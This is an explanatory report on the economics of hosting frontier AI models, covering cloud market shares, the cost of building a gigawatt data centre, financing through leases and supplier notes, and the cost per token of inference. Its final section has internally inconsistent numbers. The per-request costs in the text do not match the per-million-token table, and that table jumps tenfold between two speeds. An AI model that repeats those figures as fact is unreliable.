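# The economics of hosting frontier AI: capital costs, inference costs and the power of large cloud providers

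## What does hosting a frontier AI model involve, and who does it?

Hosting an AI model means running it on computers that take in requests from many users and return answers. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs whole data centres for this, and its developer may own none of them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. Other AI labs, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, belong to companies that own huge numbers of computers.

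Cloud companies rent out computers that customers use over the internet. The independent labs rent mainly from the largest of these companies, the hyperscalers: Amazon (whose cloud business is AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). The hyperscalers also resell the labs' models, invest in the labs and develop competing models. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller, investor and competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper. AWS supplies Anthropic with chips and sells Claude to its business customers.

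Labs publish little about what hosting costs them. The fullest account is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. It shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, from metered use of the models and from subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Anthropic is growing very fast and sells mostly to businesses, so its accounts may look quite different from those of OpenAI, which has around a billion users.

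### One request, from the user to the chip and back

When an office worker pastes a ten-page contract into a chat application and asks for a summary, the application sends the text to a server. The server identifies the account, checks that it is within its usage limit and passes the request to a data centre where a copy of the model has spare capacity.

Software there cuts the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and replaces every token with a number. The contract becomes several thousand tokens. The numbers then go to accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. The model consists of parameters, a set of numbers too large for the memory of a single chip, so the host spreads each copy over several accelerators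 connected by very fast links.

The accelerators process the whole contract in parallel, then produce the summary one token at a time. They calculate a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the accelerators repeat the calculation. The server sends each token back as it is produced, which is why answers in a chat window appear gradually. It also counts input and output tokens, because most business customers pay by the token. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers on consumption-based fees, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). When a customer uses an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, the whole process repeats at each step, which increases the token count.

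All of this is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters. Both use a lab's compute, the accelerator capacity it has available, and labs divide it differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and training combined. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than large training runs. A lab's total compute bill therefore doesn't show how much it spends on serving customers.

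The accelerators sit in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network connections. The chips account for about half of the electricity that an AI data centre can draw, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*; the rest goes to other server equipment and to running the building. Electrical power is a convenient measure of a data centre's size. OpenAI's reported capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

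### The layers of supply

The AI supply chain has five layers. Chip companies design accelerators. Data-centre owners provide buildings with power and cooling, and fill them with those chips. Cloud companies rent out the computing capacity, along with the software to manage it. Labs train the models, and application companies turn the models into products that people use. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* instead treats data centres and cloud as one layer and adds another for data. Separating data centres from cloud is useful here because one company can own a machine while another rents it to the final customer.

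The table places seven companies in these layers. CoreWeave stands for the neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators.

| Company | Designs chips | Data centres | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Owns | AWS | Nova | Alexa |
| Microsoft | Maia, but relies mostly on Nvidia | Owns, and rents some | Azure | MAI | Copilot |
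| Google | TPU | Owns | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Gemini app |
| OpenAI | With Broadcom | Rents nearly all | Sells access to its models only | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | No | Rents; plans its own | Sells access to its models only | Claude | Claude apps, Claude Code |
| Nvidia | GPUs | Minor | Minor | Nemotron (open-weight) | Minor |
| CoreWeave | No | Owns and leases | Yes | No | No |

Economists call it vertical integration when one firm owns several layers. Google is the most integrated, since it does most of its AI work on its own chips and its own lab competes at the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft also have a product in every column, but Epoch AI judges that their in-house labs appear to be much less advanced than Google's. Both companies also earn money by hosting other labs' models.

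Anthropic is close to the opposite case, because it gets its chips, buildings and power by contract and other companies carry the assets on their books. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). This may change slightly, as the prospectus also includes plans for Anthropic's own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

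Some companies don't fit neatly into one column. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. Meta has no cloud business and owns many accelerators, but still rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in 2026, trains its own models and also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete directly with xAI.

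### Three routes to a model

A customer can buy access to a model directly from the lab, buy it through a cloud marketplace, or use an open-weight model. The choice determines who runs the machines, who sends the bill and who deals with the customer.

The simplest way to get access to a model is to buy it directly from the lab. A person subscribes to ChatGPT or Claude, or a business connects its software to the lab's API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The lab operates the software that serves the model, bills the customer, knows who the customer is, sets the usage limits and can close the account. Another company usually owns the machines that run the model. A business that buys Claude from Anthropic does not need a contract with Amazon or Google, but its service depends on those companies keeping the accelerators running.

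In a cloud marketplace, the cloud company stands between the lab and the customer. Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock, offers nearly 100 models from several developers. When a customer uses Claude there, AWS runs the machines and the serving software, sets the usage limits and adds the charge to the customer's AWS bill, according to *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic's guide for software developers. AWS also handles the prompts and answers, and promises not to share them with Anthropic. The customer relationship is therefore largely Amazon's. Anthropic still books the whole sale as its own revenue, and pays for the compute plus a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

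Customers choose the marketplace more for convenience and compliance than for price. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* confirms that the basic price per token is the same on Bedrock as from Anthropic. A company that already keeps its systems on AWS can use the same log-ins, audit records and invoice, and a public body may need a security certification such as the US government's FedRAMP High, which Bedrock has. The drawback is delay, since new Claude features reach Bedrock on Amazon's schedule.

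Since May 2026 AWS customers have also had a hybrid option, Claude Platform on AWS. They sign in with AWS credentials and pay through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's systems. Some requests may run on another company's cloud. Customers accept terms from both firms and must ask Anthropic for higher usage limits. AWS recommends the hybrid as the default for start-ups that already use its cloud, which is a little surprising because Anthropic runs the service. "Buying Claude through Amazon" can therefore describe two arrangements, and Amazon handles the customer's prompts in only one of them.

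The remaining route is to host an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Any firm with enough hardware can do this without a continuing relationship with the developer. A customer that owns suitable machines runs everything itself and pays for equipment, electricity and staff instead of tokens. A customer that doesn't can rent accelerators from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. The cloud company keeps the machines running and bills for the time, whether or not they are in use, while the customer operates the model.

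Many customers will want neither job, and the hyperscalers also sell ready-to-use access to open-weight models. For customers who buy this access, as for Bedrock users, the cloud company runs the machines, sends the bill and holds the customer relationship. But these customers can move the same model to another host without asking the developer, whereas Claude and GPT are available only from hosts that have an agreement with the lab.

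### Shares of the cloud market, and why they mislead about AI

Three companies take most of the general cloud market. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of worldwide cloud infrastructure spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3% and CoreWeave 2%. The market totaled $168 billion that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. At the end of 2025, AWS had 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Google has since gained share while AWS and Microsoft have lost share, and the three companies' combined share has fallen from 63% to 61%.

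Labs now appear in this ranking too. Synergy gives Anthropic 2% of the market, or about $3.4 billion for the quarter. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue the previous quarter, so Synergy evidently counts only part of its sales. Synergy may also count some capacity twice, first when a hyperscaler rents it to Anthropic and again when Anthropic sells its use to customers.

Shares of AI compute look different from shares of cloud revenue, chiefly because they measure the accelerators each company owns, including the ones it keeps for itself. *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* explains that Synergy adds up revenue from rented computing of every kind, including raw machines, platforms for building software and privately hosted clouds. Revenue from hosting a retailer's customer database therefore counts in Synergy's figures, just as revenue from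 renting out accelerators does.

A company's share of the cloud market can differ from its share of AI compute. Google has 16% of the cloud market but owns around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. It rents some of that capacity out and uses the rest for DeepMind's research, for Search and for choosing which advertisements to show. Meta has no cloud business, and so no share of the cloud market, yet Epoch AI ranks it among the four largest owners of AI compute. Microsoft's market share overstates the compute it owns, because capacity that it rents from a neocloud and rents on to customers adds to Azure's revenue but not to the number of chips Microsoft owns. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

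The hyperscalers do not publish how much AI capacity they have available to rent, which a lab looking for a host would want to know. Epoch AI considers Amazon, Microsoft and Google "almost certainly" the three largest AI clouds, but finds it unclear whether hyperscalers devote more of their accelerators to cloud customers, to their own labs or to their own products.

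## Why does AI computing capacity cost so much to build, and who can finance it?

AI computing capacity is expensive mainly because of the equipment inside data centers. One gigawatt of capacity, roughly half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, costs between $30 billion and $47 billion to build, according to estimates from 2026. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of that cost. Few companies can pay that much from their own cash, and by late 2026 some of the largest were spending more on construction and equipment than their businesses brought in.

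### The cost of one gigawatt

In October 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $39.5 billion if the owner installs Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). A Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet holding 72 GPUs, costs about $7.52 million and draws about 220 kilowatts. Cooling and other equipment also need power, so one gigawatt is enough for about 3,557 racks. The table multiplies Bernstein's prices per rack by that number and adds the firm's figures for the rest of the site.

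| Part of the data centre | Cost ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, without their memory | 14.1 | 36% |
| Memory and storage | 6.4 | 16% |
| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| Other server parts | 2.1 | 5% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Power equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling plant | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Total | 39.5 | 100% |

Much of the accelerators' price is profit. *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), puts Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre GPUs at roughly 75%. On that basis about $10 billion of the $14.1 billion is Nvidia's gross profit, which gives large buyers a strong reason to design their own chips.

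A company that uses its own chips saves less on the whole data centre than the price of a server suggests. One of Google's TPU systems costs about $2.69 million, little more than a third of the price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. But it also draws much less power, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 9,783 of them and costs $39 billion in total. Bernstein's lowest estimate is $34.6 billion, for a data centre using OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno. The figures for Google and OpenAI are less certain because both companies publish less about their hardware than Nvidia does. The estimates are also for spending per gigawatt, and chips differ in how much computing they do with the same power.

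Other estimates are higher and lower, partly because some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others count all the power the site draws. Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* for its data-centre database, estimates $38 billion per gigawatt by the first measure, which is typically about $30 billion by the second. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), also uses the second measure but arrives at $41 billion. The highest figure, up to $47 billion, came from the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). He assumed $9.1 million per rack, and using Bernstein's lower rack price alone would reduce his total by $5.6 billion.

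### Why money turns into capacity slowly

A company that raises $40 billion can't have a gigawatt of computing capacity running the same year. It first has to get the chips, and their production depends on a few specialised firms, above all the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory. High-bandwidth memory takes far more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so other memory becomes scarce when these companies make more of it for AI.

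Memory prices are therefore hard to plan around. In its October model, Bernstein cut its assumed price for the newest high-bandwidth memory from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte and raised its price for ordinary server memory from $14.85 to $16.45. It warned that it might soon have to revise these figures.

Building the site takes longer still. The large data centres covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, based partly on projected dates. A grid connection can take several years, and Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft describes electricity, rather than land, as the main constraint in many places. Lee and Greenbaum also cite shortages of specialised workers and of transformers, switchgear and turbines. Some developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid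 connection, and may end up paying for both.

Because of these delays, some of the hardware that suppliers have shipped is not yet running. Bernstein expects suppliers to ship enough AI equipment worldwide in 2026 to draw 35.5 gigawatts, but expects only about 18 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States. Part of the difference is equipment going to other countries, and Bernstein attributes another part to the lag between shipping and installation.

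The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. It also estimates that a company should be willing to pay at least double the US price of electricity to open a year sooner. Companies that secured power and ordered chips two years ago have an advantage that newcomers can't quickly match, so a lab that needs more compute this year has to rent it from one of them.

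### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

A data centre's owner pays most of the cost at the start and earns the money back over several years. To compare that cost with yearly revenue, economists convert it into equal annual payments:

A = C · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

C is the purchase price, r is the yearly cost of capital, n is the number of years the equipment stays in service, and A is the payment due at the end of each year. A payment due in t years is worth A/(1 + r)^t today, so all n payments together are worth A · (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r. The payments exactly repay the price with interest when this total equals C, and solving for A gives the formula.

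Servers bought for $10 billion that last five years and are worth nothing afterwards would cost $2 billion a year without interest. At 4% interest they would cost $2.25 billion a year, and at 9% they would cost $2.57 billion.

| Years in service | Yearly cost at 4% | Yearly cost at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.60 billion | $3.95 billion |
| 5 | $2.25 billion | $2.57 billion |
| 6 | $1.91 billion | $2.23 billion |
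| 7 | $1.67 billion | $1.99 billion |

The company that pays 9% therefore spends about $325 million (14%) more a year on identical machines. To earn the same profit, it has to charge more, keep its accelerators busier or get more work out of them. This is a handicap because customers compare prices per token, although a company with better chips or software could overcome it.

Epoch AI uses the same formula to estimate that a hyperscaler pays about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt of computing equipment. In its model, every $10 billion of servers and networking costs about $2.4 billion a year, while $10 billion of buildings, which last much longer, costs about $1.3 billion.

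Electricity costs much less than the data centre itself. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site would spend about $1.3 billion a year on power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly high price. Spreading the $39.5 billion cost of a Vera Rubin data centre evenly over six years comes to $6.6 billion a year before interest, so an accelerator costs its owner nearly as much when idle as when in use.

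### How fast do accelerators lose value?

The table also shows how much the yearly cost depends on service life. Servers financed at 9% that last six years cost slightly less per year than servers financed at 4% that last five. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of a gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

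Nobody knows yet which figure is right for today's chips, but companies have to choose one because accounting rules require them to spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a process called depreciation. Google uses six years for servers and network equipment, Amazon five, Meta four to five and Microsoft two to six, according to 东方财富网. CoreWeave uses six. A longer period lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. For the $26.8 billion of racks in Bernstein's gigawatt, switching from six years to four would cut yearly profit before tax by about $2.2 billion, even though the company would have spent the same amount of cash.

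The argument for assuming a short chip life is that Nvidia releases a new generation every year, and each does much more computing per dollar than the last. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 accelerator that its owner writes off at $10,000 a year over five years. If newer chips make it uneconomic to run after three years, the accounts still show $20,000 of value that the chip can no longer earn.

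AI chips may stay useful for years because older ones can move to easier work. A lab that trains its next model on the newest hardware can still use older accelerators to answer simple requests or generate training data. Lee and Greenbaum find that rental prices for Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and the later H100 still suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. They note that those prices may only reflect the present shortage, when customers will rent almost any chip.

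Rental prices are the best evidence available, and for now they support the companies' longer schedules. Electricity is cheap relative to the chips, so an owner with spare power has little reason to switch off an old accelerator that still earns something. But an owner that can't get more power may want to replace old accelerators early, because they take electricity that more productive ones could use. If chip supply grows faster than demand, rental prices will fall and the shorter estimates will look more plausible.

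### Who has the money?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Plans for 2026 have since risen. Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. Some of this money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

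The four companies and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and some unrelated purchases. It includes leases that run for up to 30 years, so it isn't comparable with a single year's capital spending.

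The five companies used to pay for their capital spending comfortably with income from cloud computing, advertising and software. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that this spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their operations generate. The Next Web reported that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had turned negative at Alphabet and Meta.

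Sources disagree about when spending overtook cash for the group as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives the third quarter of 2026 as the likely date for these five companies. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, says America's largest technology companies reached that point a year earlier. The post may cover different companies or measure spending differently. Either way, the hyperscalers now need outside money too, and their remaining advantage is that lenders trust them.

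### Who owns the compute?

Years of this spending have left the same five companies with most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier Epoch AI post put the share at about two-thirds, so the estimate has shifted by a few points as the data have changed.

No public register of accelerators exists, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on indirect evidence. It uses the revenue of chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, to estimate how many chips they have sold. It then divides those chips among owners with the help of company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases.

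The chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. It divides each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's rate. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI repeats the whole calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result.

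The conversion matters most for Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which TPUs supply almost 4 million (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million). If TPUs do less useful work in practice than their maximum rate suggests, this estimate overstates Google's share. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the estimated total, which leaves out chips smuggled into China, although Epoch AI doubts that these would change the overall picture.

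Epoch AI also counts chips when their makers record the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. And because it counts chips by owner, its shares are a poor guide to how much compute goes into frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

The 71% figure is good evidence of who can finance AI capacity. Only a very large error in it would change the conclusion that a few rich companies own most of the machines.

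### How companies pay without the cash

AI labs most often rent computing capacity. A lease spreads a huge upfront payment over time and leaves someone else to raise the capital. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, and he judged that they could not have financed large data centres alone. By renting from a hyperscaler, they in effect use its credit as well as its machines. Lenders are more willing to finance a building that Microsoft has promised to rent for 15 years than one that depends on a young lab.

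Companies that can borrow easily also use leases to keep debt out of their accounts. The best-documented case is Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, a project of about 2 gigawatts and $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 at 6.58% interest. Meta will rent the site under a series of four-year leases from 2029. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

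This costs Meta more than borrowing in its own name. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it adds at least one percentage point to the interest rate, or more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. In return, neither the future rent nor the guarantee yet appears as a liability on Meta's balance sheet. The venture is 90% debt-financed, so a fall of just over 10% in the site's value would wipe out the owners' stake. The rating agency Moody's found that the hyperscalers together had about $970 billion of lease commitments, with $660 billion of that off their balance sheets.

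Neoclouds such as CoreWeave have also borrowed against the chips themselves, much as airlines borrow against aircraft, but aircraft keep their value much longer. A lender who fears that accelerators will be obsolete in three years will want to be repaid within three. At 9% interest, repaying $10 billion of servers over three years instead of five raises the yearly payment from $2.57 billion to $3.95 billion, which a new company may not earn enough to pay.

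Finally, the seller can provide the money. Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom is unusually well documented because Anthropic's October 2026 filing included the contract. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal promises to pay later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a quarterly fee. The notes can only cover that fee, so Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. They carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest compounds, because each quarter it is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

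The debt can therefore grow quickly. A $1 billion note at 9% becomes about $1.09 billion after one year and would reach $1.56 billion after five. If all $42 billion were outstanding, the notes would add about $3.9 billion of interest in a year. That may still suit Anthropic, which gets the chips now and pays once it has more revenue. The arrangement works well as long as revenue from the chips grows faster than the debt, but the interest keeps accumulating even if that growth stalls.

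Meta could probably have borrowed for Hyperion at about 5.5%. At that rate, $10 billion of servers would cost $2.34 billion a year over five years, against $2.57 billion at Anthropic's 9%. The comparison is rough because the loans differ in length and security, but it is more realistic than comparing 4% with 9%, and it suggests that Anthropic's disadvantage is closer to 10% than to the 14% those rates imply.

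Sellers also buy shares in their customers. Amazon and Google both attach conditions to their investments in Anthropic, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A lab that sells shares has no fixed date for repaying the money, but it gives the investor a share of future profits and possibly some influence.

### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all renting that company's accelerators. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in a growing customer, yet no outside customer has paid anything. Other companies may take the revenue as a sign of strong demand and build more data centres.

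Such deals also concentrate losses, because if Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose a tenant and a borrower at once. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the links between chip designers, clouds, labs and data-centre owners could spread trouble at one company through the whole industry. He points out that earlier building booms, from railways to telecoms, often ended in financial stress when demand fell short of expectations.

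The main reply is that much of the money does come from outside. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from businesses paying for what they use. Supplier finance can also be reasonable when a young company is growing fast and the supplier understands the equipment better than a bank would. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate in January, but added that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

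The reply is convincing about demand today, but less so about who would bear the losses if demand fell. In principle, Broadcom could lease Anthropic's chips to someone else after a default, which makes the notes safer than an ordinary loan to a start-up. But if Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had fallen generally, other labs would need fewer chips too, and the chips would rent for much less.

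## What does it cost to answer a request?

An ordinary request costs the owner of the machines well under a cent. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, a hardware comparison from October 2026, uses prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, about the size of a long contract and its summary. One such request to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, costs about 0.06 cents on Nvidia's GB300 system if the answer arrives at 64 tokens a second, and about 0.6 cents at 157. An agent on a long task can use millions of tokens and costs far more.

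Most of the public evidence on these costs comes from open-weight models.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages, called prefill and decoding. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token, called keys and values. During decoding, they use these stored results to generate the answer one token at a time. Without this key-value cache, they would have to process the whole prompt again for every token of the answer.

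At every step of decoding, the accelerators have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the cache.

Reading from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can do about 600 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one 16-bit parameter, but producing one token for one user needs only two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The arithmetic units are therefore mostly idle during decoding for a single user. They stay busy during prefill because the accelerator uses each parameter for thousands of prompt tokens at once.

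A machine that holds 100 GB of parameters and reads 8 terabytes a second can read all its parameters at most 80 times a second. Each step requires one full read and produces one token per user, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. But the machine can use each parameter it fetches for many requests. With a batch of 64 users, each can still get 80 tokens a second, and the machine produces about 5,100 in total for almost the same cost.

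Batching stops helping when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one step on a single accelerator as

step time = max( p · N / B , 2 · N · b / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the number of operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time spent reading the parameters from memory, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. They are equal when b = p · C / (2 · B), whatever the size of the model, which is about 300 requests for an H100 with 16-bit parameters. Extra users add almost nothing to the cost until the batch reaches this size, after which each one slows down all the others and the cost per token stops falling.

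This formula leaves out the cache, which users can't share in the same way because each has a different conversation. Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache for every token of context. A user with 100,000 tokens of context adds 36 GB of reading to each step, and with more than seven such users the machine spends longer reading caches than parameters. Erdil calculates that, at $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone would cost $6.06 per million output tokens. Newer designs compress the cache, and DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much.

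Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long both stages take for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the rack needs about 0.1 seconds of computing to read the 800,000 prompt tokens. Writing the 100,000 answer tokens takes about 0.9 seconds, nearly all of it spent moving data. Larger batches raise output until about 870 users share the rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that limit falls to about 130 users.

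Real systems are slower than this. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs, it found the hardware achieved about 65% of its advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of its memory bandwidth, partly because the chips have to exchange data with each other. At 30% of its bandwidth, the machine in the example would make 24 steps a second instead of 80.

The difference between the two stages also explains why hosts charge less for input than for output. Erdil estimates that a host gets about three times as much useful arithmetic from its chips during prefill as during decoding, so input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens. In 2025 DeepSeek charged a quarter as much for new input to its R1 model as for output.

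### The cost of a million tokens

The cost per token follows from the hourly cost of the machine and the number of tokens it produces:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost × 10^6 / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of paid-for time in which a machine does useful work. If a machine costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second while working, a million tokens cost $1.39 at 60% utilisation and $4.17 at 20%, with the same chips and model.

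A host with few customers has a higher cost per token because its machines are idle more often and, when they do run, process small batches, which yield fewer tokens per second. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in batch size, so a medium-sized host can get much of it.

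Large hosts also need proportionally less spare capacity. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress varies by roughly the square root of its average. A host with an average of 100 requests in progress needs room for about 130 to handle all but the rarest peaks, so its average utilisation can't go much above 77%. A host with an average of 10,000 needs room for about 10,300 and can reach 97%.

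Real requests aren't independent, because most people in a region work and sleep at the same times. Customers in other time zones help even out demand, and so does work that can wait. The host DeepInfra charges 0.8 times its standard price for its slower "Flex" service and 1.5 times for priority. A lab can also use idle machines for its own research at night.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published the costs of running its V3 and R1 models. The figures are now old, but few developers have disclosed as much about a real service. Over 24 hours, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the service used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072. The servers handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, so the average cost was about 11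 cents per million tokens, input and output combined.

That average combines reading input with writing output, which costs much more per token. DeepSeek reported that a server handled about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's input would occupy about 95 servers and its output about 131, which together match the reported average number of servers. Reading therefore cost about 6 cents per million tokens and writing about 30 cents.

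DeepSeek also calculated that it would have taken in $562,027 that day, or 545% more than its costs, if it had charged R1 prices for every token. The company cautioned that its real revenue was much lower, as The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* (2025) reported. V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The cost figure also leaves out training and staff. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore good evidence of what serving a large model cost in 2025, but not of what a lab earns.

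### Why faster answers cost more

Each user gets about one token per step, so to answer faster, a host has to shorten the steps. It can put fewer users in each batch, which leaves less cache to read and less arithmetic to do, or spread the model over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller part. Both methods use more hardware per user.

SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm behind the October comparison, measures this trade-off in a public benchmark called InferenceX. The table shows its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The costs are per million tokens, input and output combined, for a hyperscaler that owns the chips.

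| Tokens per second for each user | Cost on GB200 | Cost on GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | $0.057 | $0.065 |
| 111 | $0.085 | $0.107 |
| 157 | $0.989 | $0.665 |

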